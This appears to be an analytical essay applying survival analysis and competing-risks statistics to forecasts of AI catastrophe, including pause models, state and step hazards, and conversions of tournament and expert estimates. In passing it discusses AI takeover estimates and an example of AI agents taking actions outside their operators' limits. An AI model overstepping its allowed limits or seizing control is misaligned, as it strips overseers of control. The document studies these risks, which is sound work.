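# Modeling AI catastrophe as a time-varying hazard with competing risks

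## Hazard rates, cumulative risk and competing causes

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event happens. Medical researchers use it to study how long patients live after a heart attack, and engineers use it to study how long parts last. The same tools work for an event that has never happened, if someone estimates how likely it is in each coming year. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* (Sandberg, 2017) applied them to threats to humanity as a whole, and economists now apply them to catastrophe from artificial intelligence.

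These tools are useful because most practical questions about AI risk are about timing. A company has to decide whether to release a model now or in a year, and a government may have to decide whether to order a pause. A single probability of AI catastrophe does not settle such questions, because it does not specify when the danger would arrive or whether a delay would avoid it or just postpone it.

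*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) defines catastrophe as an event that kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to about zero, while *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) defines it as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Loss of control need not kill everyone, so the probabilities of these two events are not interchangeable.

### From a hazard rate to a probability

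The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens at a given moment, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard rate of 10% a year for 2030 therefore applies only if the catastrophe has not happened before 2030. Someone in 2026 who thinks it could happen before 2030 should put the chance that it happens in 2030 below 10%.

Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. If h(u) is the hazard rate at time u, then H(t) is the area under the curve of h from now until t:

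H(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h(u) du

The survival probability, meaning the chance that no catastrophe has happened by time t, is e^(−H(t)). The probability of catastrophe within the period is what remains:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

The exponential comes from multiplying many small chances of survival. If we divide the period into n short slices, each with an equal share H/n of the cumulative hazard H, the chance of surviving one slice is 1 − H/n. The chance of surviving all of them is (1 − H/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−H) as the slices get shorter.

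In Gan's example, a hazard rate of 0.01 a month gives a cumulative hazard of H = 0.12 over twelve months, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11.3%. Adding the monthly rates would give 12%, which is too high because it counts the later months' risk in full even in worlds where the catastrophe has already happened. The gap grows quickly as H rises. A cumulative hazard of 1 gives a probability of 63.2%, and a cumulative hazard of 2 gives 86.5%. H has no upper limit, but the probability never reaches 100%. The inverse formula is H = −ln(1 − P), so a 75% probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, about 1.386.

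P depends only on the total hazard over the period. A hazard of 0.01 in each of twelve months gives 11.3% for the year, and so does a hazard of 0.12 in June and zero in every other month. The timing still matters for decisions, because protection that arrives in July avoids about half of the danger in the first case and none in the second.

### Why a probability needs a date

People who work on AI often give estimates of "p(doom)", an informal name for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. In a comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), one reader noted that the same person may give a high figure for 2100 and a low one for 2030. These figures are consistent if the person thinks that today's language models will stall short of human-level intelligence, and that whatever does reach it will be hard to align with human intentions. Two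 people who both answer "40%" may therefore hold very different views if one means this decade and the other means ever.

When Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026, he wrote of "a meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", wording that includes neither a probability nor a date (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). In November, he put the risk of an AI takeover at about 10% over the next year (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) and near 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" on Earth and that people who wanted to stop them could not,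 according to a lecture transcribed in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026).

Because the two estimates have dates, they can be converted into hazard rates. A 10% chance over one year is a cumulative hazard of 0.105. If that rate continued, the chance over three years would be 27%. A 50% chance over three years requires a cumulative hazard of 0.693, which leaves 0.588 for the second and third years together, or about 0.29 a year, nearly three times the first-year rate. Together, the estimates imply that the hazard rises steeply. Some of that rise could come from a difference in assumptions, since the three-year estimate is conditional on how companies behave and the one-year estimate may not be. An undated 50% estimate would not allow this analysis, because it would fit a steep rise, a slow rise, or a flat rate over a lifetime.

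### Several causes, one first event

Things other than AI could also end civilization. Statisticians call events competing risks if whichever happens first prevents the others. Someone who dies of heart disease cannot later die of prostate cancer, and if a nuclear war ends civilization in 2040, AI cannot end it in 2050.

There are as many hazards as there are competing risks, as Allignol, Schumacher and colleagues (2011) stress in *Understanding competing risks*, and an analysis that leaves one out is incomplete. Each cause k has its own cause-specific hazard, h_k: the chance per unit of time that this cause strikes now, given that nothing has struck yet and with all the other causes still present. The cause-specific hazards add up to the overall hazard, and the overall survival probability S(t) comes from that sum in the usual way. The probability that cause k strikes first, by time t, is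 its cumulative incidence:

F_k(t) = ∫₀ᵗ h_k(u) S(u) du

Andersen, Abildstrom and Rosthøj (2002) explain the product inside the integral in *Competing risks as a multi-state model*. For cause k to strike at time u, the world must first reach u without any cause having struck, which has probability S(u), and cause k must then strike at that moment. Since S(u) depends on every hazard, the cumulative incidence of AI catastrophe depends on the hazard of nuclear war, even if the two are unrelated. Andersen and colleagues call the name "cumulative incidence" unfortunate because it is easily confused with a cumulative hazard.

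If all the hazards are constant and add up to h, the integral simplifies to a share multiplied by a total:

F_k(t) = (h_k / h) × (1 − e^(−ht))

Suppose the hazard of AI catastrophe is 3% a year and the hazard from all other causes is 1% a year, for 50 years. The cumulative hazard is 0.04 × 50 = 2, so the chance that something ends civilization in that period is 86.5%. AI accounts for three quarters of the hazard at all times, so it accounts for three quarters of that probability. The chance that AI ends civilization first is therefore 64.8%, and the chance that another cause does so first is 21.6%. In the remaining 13.5% of cases, no catastrophe occurs.

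Ignoring the other causes and putting AI's own cumulative hazard, 0.03 × 50 = 1.5, into the survival formula gives 77.7%. This is the standard mistake in the field. Andersen and colleagues point out that 1 − e^(−H) no longer gives the cumulative incidence of a single cause once others are present. The result is never below the true cumulative incidence, and it is close only when the other hazards are small. In this example, the mistake overstates the probability by about one percentage point over ten years (25.9% against 24.7%) and by thirteen over fifty.

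Allignol and colleagues suggest thinking of the process as a two-step simulation. The sum of the hazards determines when the first event happens, and their ratio at that moment determines which event it is. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, gives an example that separates the steps. An AI agent makes repeated attempts at a task, and each attempt can end in approved completion or in an action outside the operator's limits. If both endings have a 1% chance per attempt, the agent oversteps within ten attempts in about 9% of runs. If both have a 10% chance, the figure is about 45%. The ratio is the same in both cases, so half of all runs would end in an overstep if attempts were unlimited, but runs tend to end sooner when the chances per attempt are higher.

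The ratio can also produce counterintuitive results. Suppose a policy halves the AI hazard from 3% to 1.5% a year and cuts the hazard from other causes by three quarters, from 1% to 0.25%. The chance of AI catastrophe within 50 years falls from 64.8% to 50%. But the chance that AI is the first cause, with no time limit, rises from 75% to 86%, because the hazard from other causes fell by a larger proportion.

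### What data on first events cannot show

The 77.7% figure could be the probability of an AI catastrophe within 50 years if all other causes were removed, but it is not the probability that an AI catastrophe happens first. Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018), in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings*, call these the risks "under elimination" and "without elimination" of competing events, respectively. The risk under elimination is reasonable to want to know, and people have asked about it for diseases since Daniel Bernoulli in 1760, but the answer depends on an assumption that no record of first events can test.

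Suppose we had the best possible data, with records of whether, when and how each of a million civilizations like ours ended. After 50 years, AI has ended 64.8% of them, other causes have ended 21.6%, and 13.5% are intact. If removing the other causes changed nothing else, the AI catastrophes would still happen and the intact civilizations would stay intact. But we wouldn't know how many of the other 21.6% AI would have ended by year 50, because their records stop when another cause ended them.

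If nuclear wars mostly come out of the same arms race that makes AI dangerous, nearly all of that group might have gone on to an AI catastrophe, and the answer is close to 86.5%. If wars mostly hit civilizations where AI development was slow, hardly any would have, and the answer is close to 64.8%. The 77.7% figure lies in between because it treats the causes as independent, which amounts to assuming that about three fifths of the group would have met an AI catastrophe in time. The million records are equally consistent with all three assumptions.

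Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that a model with independent causes can exactly reproduce any data on competing causes of death. In these models, each individual has a potential survival time for every cause, meaning the age at death if that cause were the only one. Data on actual deaths contain only the shortest of these times and the corresponding cause. A good fit from a model with independent causes is therefore no evidence that the causes are independent. Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability, because infinitely many models with dependent causes also fit the data but give different predictions of what would happen if one cause were removed.

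Tsiatis's example shows how large the error can be. Two causes of death have potential survival times with the joint survival function exp(−0.1·t₁ − 0.2·t₂ − θ·t₁·t₂), where θ governs their dependence. If only the first cause operated, the true chance of surviving to age 10 would be e^(−1), or 37%, whatever the value of θ. If θ is 0.02, an analyst who had perfect data on deaths but assumed independence would calculate e^(−2), or 14%.

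Later work found a partial way around the theorem. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) sets out conditions under which explanatory variables, such as each patient's age, restore identifiability for some common types of model. This approach needs many cases that differ in measurable ways, but there is only one civilization, and nothing has ended it so far. AI agents come closer to meeting this requirement because they run thousands of times and leave logs. But Bouke audited 102 safety evaluations of agents and found only 20 that recorded both overstepping and safe stopping, and none that reported everything needed to estimate the full set of competing hazards.

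Young and colleagues also point out that "removing" a cause is not a well-defined act. Removing nuclear war would take a specific intervention, such as negotiated disarmament, missile defences or a much stronger international authority, and each of these would probably change the AI hazard as well. If so, even the range from 64.8% to 86.5% no longer holds.

Cumulative incidence avoids these problems because it describes the world with every cause still operating. But modelers make the assumption again when they change one hazard and hold the rest fixed, as they do in every model of a pause. Andersen and colleagues accept such calculations as a kind of sensitivity analysis, which is a fair description of those that follow.

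### A way out to safety, and three pauses

A constant hazard, however small, makes catastrophe eventually certain, because the probability of survival decays exponentially towards zero, as in Sandberg's simplest model. To avoid this conclusion, a model must include a way for the danger to end.

Multistate models, reviewed in *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (Gorfine, Cook and colleagues, 2025), list the conditions that a patient (or a world) can be in and give a rate for each possible move between them. The rates depend on the current state, so the danger can change when the state does. In the simplest version, a Markov model, the rates do not depend on how the process reached its current state. A state that nothing ever leaves is called an absorbing state. Competing risks are the special case with one starting state and several absorbing ones.

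A simple model has three states: the present, catastrophe and lasting safety. The world moves from the present to catastrophe at a rate of 1% a year and to lasting safety at 4% a year, and it never leaves either. Safety might mean a reliable method for controlling advanced AI or a ban that holds; the arithmetic is the same. Safety competes with catastrophe here as nuclear war competed with AI. Within ten years, the chance of catastrophe is (1/5) × (1 − e^(−0.5)), or 7.9%, and the chance of having reached safety is 31.5%. In the long run, the chance of catastrophe is 20% and the chance of safety is 80%. The rates are illustrative, and the calculation treats them as known, although uncertainty about the hazard rate would change the long-run figures.

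Now add a five-year pause at the start. Its effect depends entirely on what goes on during those five years.

In one version, a pure delay, neither catastrophe nor progress to safety can happen for the first five years, so the whole process starts five years late. The ten-year risk falls to 4.4%, since only five of the ten years count, but the eventual risk is still 20%. The five extra years may well be worth having for their own sake.

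In another version, the hazard stays at 1% a year during the pause, with no chance of reaching safety until the pause ends. This could happen if models already in use stay dangerous while the pause halts the work that would have made them safe. The risk of catastrophe during the pause is then 4.9%, and worlds that get through it still face a 20% risk afterward, so the eventual risk rises to 23.9%.

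In the last version, the pause is just as dangerous and the exit is still closed, but we assume that safety research accumulated during the pause lowers the later catastrophe rate from 1% to 0.5% a year. The risk remaining after the pause is then 0.5/4.5, or 11.1%, and the eventual risk for the whole path falls to 15.4%.

| Five-year pause at the start | Catastrophe within ten years | Catastrophe eventually |
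|---|---|---|
| No pause | 7.9% | 20% |
| Nothing can happen during the pause | 4.4% | 20% |
| Danger continues, exit to safety closed | 9.1% | 23.9% |
| Danger continues, exit closed, later catastrophe rate halved | 7.0% | 15.4% |

Of these pauses, the one that achieves nothing has the lowest ten-year risk. Judging pauses by risk over the next decade tends to rank such a pause too highly, because the ten-year figure excludes danger postponed beyond the decade just as it excludes danger avoided.

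A dangerous pause is worth it only if it lowers the later catastrophe rate enough to offset the risk taken during the pause. If the pause lasts five years, with a catastrophe rate of 1% a year and the exit closed, the later rate must fall by about a quarter, to 0.76% a year, just to bring the eventual risk back to 20%. A ten-year pause would need to cut the later rate nearly in half. After about 22 years, the risk from the pause alone would reach 20%, and no later improvement could make up for it.

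### State hazard and step hazard

The source of the danger determines which of these pauses a real one would resemble. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state hazard from step hazard in *Superintelligence* (2014), although the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* notes a few earlier mentions of the distinction. State hazard accrues with time spent in a condition. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is more time for it to happen. Step hazard accrues with each advance, however long the advance takes. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, among others, call it "transition risk".

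The EA Forum entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Gan divides AI risk between step risk and state risk, which seems closer to how the technology works. Training a stronger model is a step, since nobody yet knows what properties the model will have. But the model then stays in use, and every month gives it more chances to act against its developers' intentions.

The division between state and step hazards matters for any proposal to slow down. Suppose that getting from today's models to much stronger ones takes 18 months, with a state hazard of 0.01 a month along the way and a step hazard of 0.2 for the whole advance. The cumulative hazard is 0.18 + 0.2 = 0.38, which gives a 31.6% chance of catastrophe. Doubling the time to 36 months doubles the state part but not the step part, so the cumulative hazard becomes 0.56 and the chance rises to 42.9%. Slowing down raises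 the risk in this example because the extra time isn't used to lower either hazard. Gan notes that a complete halt to training stops the step hazard for as long as it lasts, while the state hazard of the models already in use continues. When training resumes, the same steps remain, and they are as dangerous as before unless somebody has used the time to make them safer.

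## Forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 read as hazard rates

Most of the hazard rates in the previous section are illustrative, because there is no way to measure the real ones. But anyone who gives probabilities of catastrophe by 2050 and by 2100 also implies an average hazard rate for the years in between. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 is a good source of such pairs, because its participants answered questions about several causes and dates.

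### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to its review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. About half were superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions, mostly about politics and economics. The rest were experts on particular dangers, typically from universities, research labs or think tanks.

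*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then debated in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each superforecaster group then merged with an expert group, debated again and submitted new forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the 59 questions.

Forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to award prizes, so for the distant questions the organizers rewarded participants for predicting what others would say. They also rewarded persuasive arguments, but few participants changed their minds, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* acknowledges. The participants who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Good judges may be less alarmed, or people who are good at guessing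 the consensus may simply stay close to it.

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The superforecasters' medians were much lower, and the gap was wider for extinction.

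| Median probability by 2100 | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9.05% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

Experts ranked AI as the likeliest cause of a catastrophe, while superforecasters ranked nuclear war first. Both groups put AI first for extinction.

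### From two dates to a rate

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of an event at P₁ by one date and P₂ by a later one. The chance of reaching the first date safely is 1 − P₁, and the chance of reaching the second is 1 − P₂. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of getting through the interval, given that the world was safe when it began. That chance equals e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard of the interval, so

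H = ln[(1 − P₁) / (1 − P₂)]

Dividing H by the number of years gives the average hazard rate.

The superforecasters' medians for an AI catastrophe were 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. If none happens by 2050, the chance of avoiding one through 2100 is therefore 0.9787/0.9927, or 98.59%. That gives a cumulative hazard of 0.0142 over the fifty years, an average of 0.028% a year. The table below repeats this calculation for the superforecasters' other dated medians, counting eight years from the tournament to the end of 2030. The pathogen questions covered only 2100, so they give no separate rates for earlier and later decades.

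| Superforecasters' medians | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per 100,000 a year, 2022–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 1 | 36 | 28 |
| Nuclear catastrophe | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% | 63 | 67 | 45 |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% | 107 | 154 | 111 |
| AI extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.01 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 |

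The superforecasters' hazard rate for an AI catastrophe is highest between 2030 and 2050 and then falls slightly. The chance of a catastrophe roughly triples between 2050 and 2100, but that interval is two and a half times as long as the one before it. For AI extinction, by contrast, the hazard rate is nearly five times higher after 2050 than in the two decades before. One reading is that the superforecasters expected later AI systems to be capable of worse things.

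The experts' median forecast for 2100 is enough by itself to calculate an average hazard rate for the whole period. A 12% chance of an AI catastrophe over 78 years is about 164 in 100,000 a year, six times the superforecasters' average of 28.

These rates are all averages, and forecasts for two dates don't show how the risk is spread between them. The answers also don't determine the hazard after 2100, which greatly affects the risk over a thousand years.

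The formula also leaves out competing risks, but this makes little difference here because the totals are small. If every catastrophe ruled out later ones, the superforecasters' AI rate for 2050–2100 would be 30 instead of 28.

### Do the causes add up?

Extinction can happen only once, so a consistent forecaster's chances of extinction from each cause must add up to their total chance of extinction. The superforecasters' medians for AI, nuclear war and engineered pathogens add up to about 0.46%, less than half of their stated total of 1%. Natural pathogens and events such as asteroid impacts add almost nothing. The experts' medians for the same three causes add up to 4.55%, against a total of 6%.

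Some of the gap may be probability that forecasters assign to causes the organizers did not ask about. But a gap can appear without any such causes, because medians need not add up even when every forecaster's own answers do. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction, a second gives nuclear war 10% and a third gives a pathogen 10%, and each rules out every other cause. Each forecaster's total is 10%, so the median total is 10%. The median for each cause is zero, because two of the three forecasters rule it out. The gap is then the full 10%, even though no forecaster assigned any probability to an unlisted cause.

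One catastrophe doesn't rule out another, because AI could still cause one after a war that killed a tenth of humanity. The probabilities for each cause can therefore add up to more than the total probability of catastrophe. The experts' medians for the three causes add up to 23%, against a total of 20%. If the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.88 × 0.92 × 0.97, or 21.5%, so overlap could explain just over half of the excess. The figure for each cause also comes from specialists in that cause, who may worry about it more than other experts do. The superforecasters' figures for each cause add up to less than their total, at 7.9% against 9.05%, even with the 1% they gave for natural pathogens.

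A model that needs both an AI hazard and a background hazard should take them from the same person's answers, rather than subtract one median from another to find the hazard of "everything else".

### How the AI forecasts fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers, and superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so than experts. Language models scored much higher than expected on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts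 8.6%.

The superforecasters' AI hazard rises about thirtyfold after 2030, presumably because they expected little dangerous AI before then. They could be wrong about that timing and still be right about how dangerous the technology is. If we keep their hazard rates but start the post-2030 rate of 36 in 100,000 per year in 2026, the chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 rises from 0.01% to about 0.18%.

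The tournament's 2030 figures are best treated as a record of what people thought before ChatGPT. Its 2100 figures are less obviously out of date, since nothing has tested them yet.

### Panels and surveys since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In one wave, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population and, separately, one on that scale that AI directly causes. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the panel's experts, answering in May and June 2026, gave the AI-caused catastrophe a 0.3% chance by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

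That post also introduced a dashboard on which four AI models answer similar questions. The published figure is the median of their answers. On September 10, 2026, it was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100.

| AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per 100,000 a year, 2026–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 67 | 86 | 62 |
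| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | 110 | 286 | 139 |

Both rows peak between 2030 and 2050, but the experts' rates are close to flat. Their median forecasts imply that a year in the late 2020s is about as dangerous as a year in the 2070s. That is a surprising belief about a technology that changes this fast, and I doubt many of the experts would endorse it if they saw it written as a rate.

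The AI models' forecasts imply a less even hazard rate. Their chance of catastrophe within twelve months is 0.01%, or 10 in 100,000. To reach 0.47% by the end of 2030, the annual rate over the following three years or so has to average about 140 in 100,000, fourteen times the first-year rate. The models' forecasts for 2050 also vary widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%. In July 2026, an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. That is some reason to take the dashboard seriously, but the superforecasters also had good results on questions that resolve quickly when they made their forecasts in 2022.

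The 2026 experts' 5% by 2100 is less than half of the 12% from the tournament's AI experts, even though AI advanced faster than either group of participants had expected. The gap may reflect who was asked rather than a change in experts' views, because the two panels contain different people and the tournament recruited experts who worked on existential risks. AI's share of the total risk is easier to compare within a panel. The 2026 experts put a catastrophe from any cause at 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so AI accounts for about half of the total at both dates. For the superforecasters of 2022, AI's share by 2050 was about a fifth.

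A survey with a looser definition of catastrophe gives much larger numbers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. The experts gave 18 of those risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if business continued as usual. A catastrophic outcome could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses, so a bad year of cybercrime might qualify even if it killed far fewer than 10% of humanity (more than 800 million people).

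The 18 risks also can't be combined into one probability without knowing how much they overlap. If they were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If they were different descriptions of the same few disasters, it could be close to 10%. Several of them, such as dangerous capabilities and AI-assisted weapons, clearly overlap.

### Christiano's "high risk"

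*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano opened a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He gave a time frame but no probability. If "high" hypothetically means 25%, the cumulative hazard is −ln(0.75), or 0.288, which averages about 9.6% a year over three years. If it means 10%, the rate is 3.5% a year, and if it means 50%, the rate is 23%. Someone who hears only "high" could therefore misjudge the annual rate by a factor of six or seven.

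In his September *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote of "a meaningful risk" and ended with an overall estimate of 4% over one year and 15% over three. These figures convert to a hazard of 4.1% in the first year and an average of 6.1% a year in the next two. He described the figures as a way to convey roughly how big he thinks the problem is, not as the output of a model.

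He gave the 10% figure for the next year two months later, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", according to the transcript in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. Taken literally, 10% is about two and a half times the September hazard. He pointed to hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems in about a month, Constantin notes, so new evidence may explain some of the increase. But he was only saying which of two orders of magnitude was closer, and someone whose estimate was 6% could say the same thing.

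According to Wells's transcript, he said in the lecture that "much of the risk is further out" than the next year. This does not show that he expects the hazard to rise. With a 10% risk in the first year and the hypothetical 25% over three, 15 of the 25 percentage points fall in the second and third years, even though the hazard rate is slightly lower then than in the first.

His September figures imply an average hazard of 5.4% a year over three years. The expert panel's figure for an AI catastrophe by 2030 implies 0.067% a year, about eighty times lower. Definitions explain some of the gap, since a takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity. But even if only one takeover in ten did so, an eightfold difference would remain, so he and the median panelist also disagree about the risk itself.

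### Where the conversion goes wrong

Forecasters who share an outlook can still give different hazard rates because they define the event differently. *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organization Redwood Research, as giving "maybe 20%" within a year. That converts to a hazard of 22% a year, about twice the rate for Christiano's 10%. But Shlegeris's event is that misalignment stops people from going about life normally, which includes collateral damage such as major wars, so the two men could agree completely about the chance of a takeover.

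Medians cause a second problem, because the hazard between two median forecasts may not match what anyone believes. Suppose one forecaster gives 4% by both 2050 and 2100, a second gives 1% by both dates, and a third gives 0% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. The medians are 1% and 4%, which imply a risk of about 3% between the two dates, although two of the three forecasters think there is none. Converting each person's forecasts to hazard rates before taking the median avoids this, but it requires the individual forecasts.

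Very small probabilities are also unreliable, and scoring does little to correct them. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If there is no AI catastrophe by 2030, a forecaster who said 0.01% gets a penalty of 0.00000001, and one who said 0.1% gets 0.000001. No realistic number of questions would let these scores distinguish the two forecasters. Yet their hazard rates for the period differ by a factor of ten, and a company weighing a release in 2027 needs that rate. The superforecasters' one-in-a-million chance of AI extinction by 2030 is best read as "negligible".

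The last fault matters most for models of a pause. An ordinary forecast covers all possible futures, including those in which governments or companies slow AI down. Such futures are plausible, since more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). The hazard rate from an ordinary forecast is therefore lower than the hazard rate of continuing at full speed.

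How much lower depends on what the forecaster expects. Christiano's figure of about 50% over three years assumes that development continues as fast as possible. Suppose a slowdown would cut this to 10%, and his overall estimate were the hypothetical 25%. He would then have to think a slowdown about 62% likely, since 0.62 × 10% + 0.38 × 50% is about 25%. Someone who took 25% as the risk without a pause and then calculated how much a pause would reduce it would be counting much of the same slowdown twice. The right starting point would be 50%, a conditional figure like Gan's 75% for a full-speed takeoff.

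Some newer surveys ask for conditional forecasts. In the MIT and Queensland study, experts gave 18 risks a more than 10% chance of catastrophe, but only five when they assumed pragmatic mitigations. The institute's dashboard varies capabilities instead. Each AI model forecasts the best score on a general capability index six months ahead, then forecasts the risk again, assuming the score lands at the 75th percentile of the range it forecast. This assumption raises the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of 1.42, from 0.47% to about 0.67%. Faster progress may also reflect other changes, such as looser regulation, so this ratio does not measure the effect of deliberately speeding AI up or slowing it down.

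## Three hazard shapes and the risk over a thousand years

The forecasts so far stop at 2100. In a 2026 paper, Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez asks how likely civilization is to collapse within 1,000 years and never recover. He calls the question deliberately ill-posed, because any defensible answer depends more on the assumed shape of the hazard rate than on the available evidence.

A calculation with three hypothetical forecasters shows how much the shape of the hazard matters. Each puts the chance of catastrophe between 2026 and 2100 at 10%.

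One of them believes in a constant hazard rate. A 10% chance over 74 years is a cumulative hazard of 0.105, or 0.142% a year. Over a thousand years at that rate, the cumulative hazard is 1.42 and the chance of catastrophe is 76%.

Another forecaster believes in a time of perils, in which the hazard rate is high now but later falls to a very low level and stays there. This forecaster expects the rate to drop to 1 in 100,000 a year in 2100. The remaining 926 years add only 0.009 to the cumulative hazard, and the chance of catastrophe over the thousand years is 11%.

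The last forecaster is unsure whether the world is dangerous. They give a 20% chance that it is, in which case there is a 50% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and otherwise they see no danger. A dangerous world that faces a 50% risk every 74 years almost never lasts a thousand years, so the forecaster's long-run probability of catastrophe is just under 20%.

| Chance of catastrophe by | 2100 | 2200 | 2500 | 3026 |
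|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 10% | 21.9% | 49.1% | 75.9% |
| Time of perils | 10% | 10.1% | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| Dangerous or safe world | 10% | 16.1% | 19.8% | 20.0% |

Reaching 2100 safely would not show who was right, since all three forecasters gave that a 90% chance.

They would also disagree about the value of safety work. A measure that permanently halves every hazard rate cuts the risk by 2100 to between 5% and 6% on all three views. Over a thousand years, it cuts the risk from 76% to 51% if the rate is constant, and from 10.8% to 5.6% in a time of perils. For the forecaster who is unsure whether the world is dangerous, it cuts the risk only from 20.0% to 19.8%, because catastrophe in a dangerous world is still almost certain over a thousand years at half the rate.

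### Sepulveda-Jimenez's three structures

Sepulveda-Jimenez compares a time-of-perils model, a Markov chain with competing risks, and a causal model in which the hazard depends on AI capability and governance.

A time-of-perils model needs a high rate, a low rate and a rule for when the hazard switches from one to the other. The example above switches at a fixed date. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* instead uses a constant yearly chance of leaving the present era. The peril in that model comes from engineered pandemics. The era ends mainly through extinction from some other cause or through an economic transformation, most likely due to AI, so the end of a time of perils is not always good. Trammell and Aschenbrenner examine whether we should expect the hazard to fall at all.

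The Markov chain extends the three-state model of present, catastrophe and lasting safety. The world moves between several phases, each with its own rates, until it reaches an absorbing state. The resulting distribution of waiting times, which statisticians call "phase-type", gives the chance of collapse by any date as well as the total chance.

Even in the three-state version, the same 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 can go with very different long-run risks. If the world moves to lasting safety at 4% a year, the chance of catastrophe over a thousand years is also about 10%, because the world has very likely reached either safety or catastrophe by 2100. At 1% a year it is 17%, and at 0.2% a year it is 42%. In each case, the catastrophe rate is chosen to match the forecast for 2100, which doesn't determine how fast the world moves to safety.

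In the causal model, the hazard rate at any time follows from the paths that capability and governance have taken. A simplified version, with a hazard proportional to the ratio of capability to governance, shows how sensitive the long-run risk can be to the ratio's growth rate. If the ratio shrinks by 1% a year, a 10% risk by 2100 becomes 18% over a thousand years. If it grows by 1% a year, the same 10% becomes 84% within three centuries, and catastrophe is practically certain well before the thousand years are over.

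Sepulveda-Jimenez starts with a range of plausible values for each rate in these models. A common factor links the rates, so when one is high the others tend to be high too. He then gives more weight to values that fit the extinction forecasts for 2100 from the 2022 tournament. The statistical method, partial pooling, treats different groups' forecasts as related but not identical, so each group's answers influence the estimates for the others.

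The resulting median probabilities of collapse within 1,000 years run from about 0.01 to 0.49. This range is wider than the uncertainty within any one model, and Sepulveda-Jimenez attributes it almost entirely to the choice of model structure. He concludes that a single figure for long-run existential risk reflects the modeler's assumptions and should not be read as a measurement.

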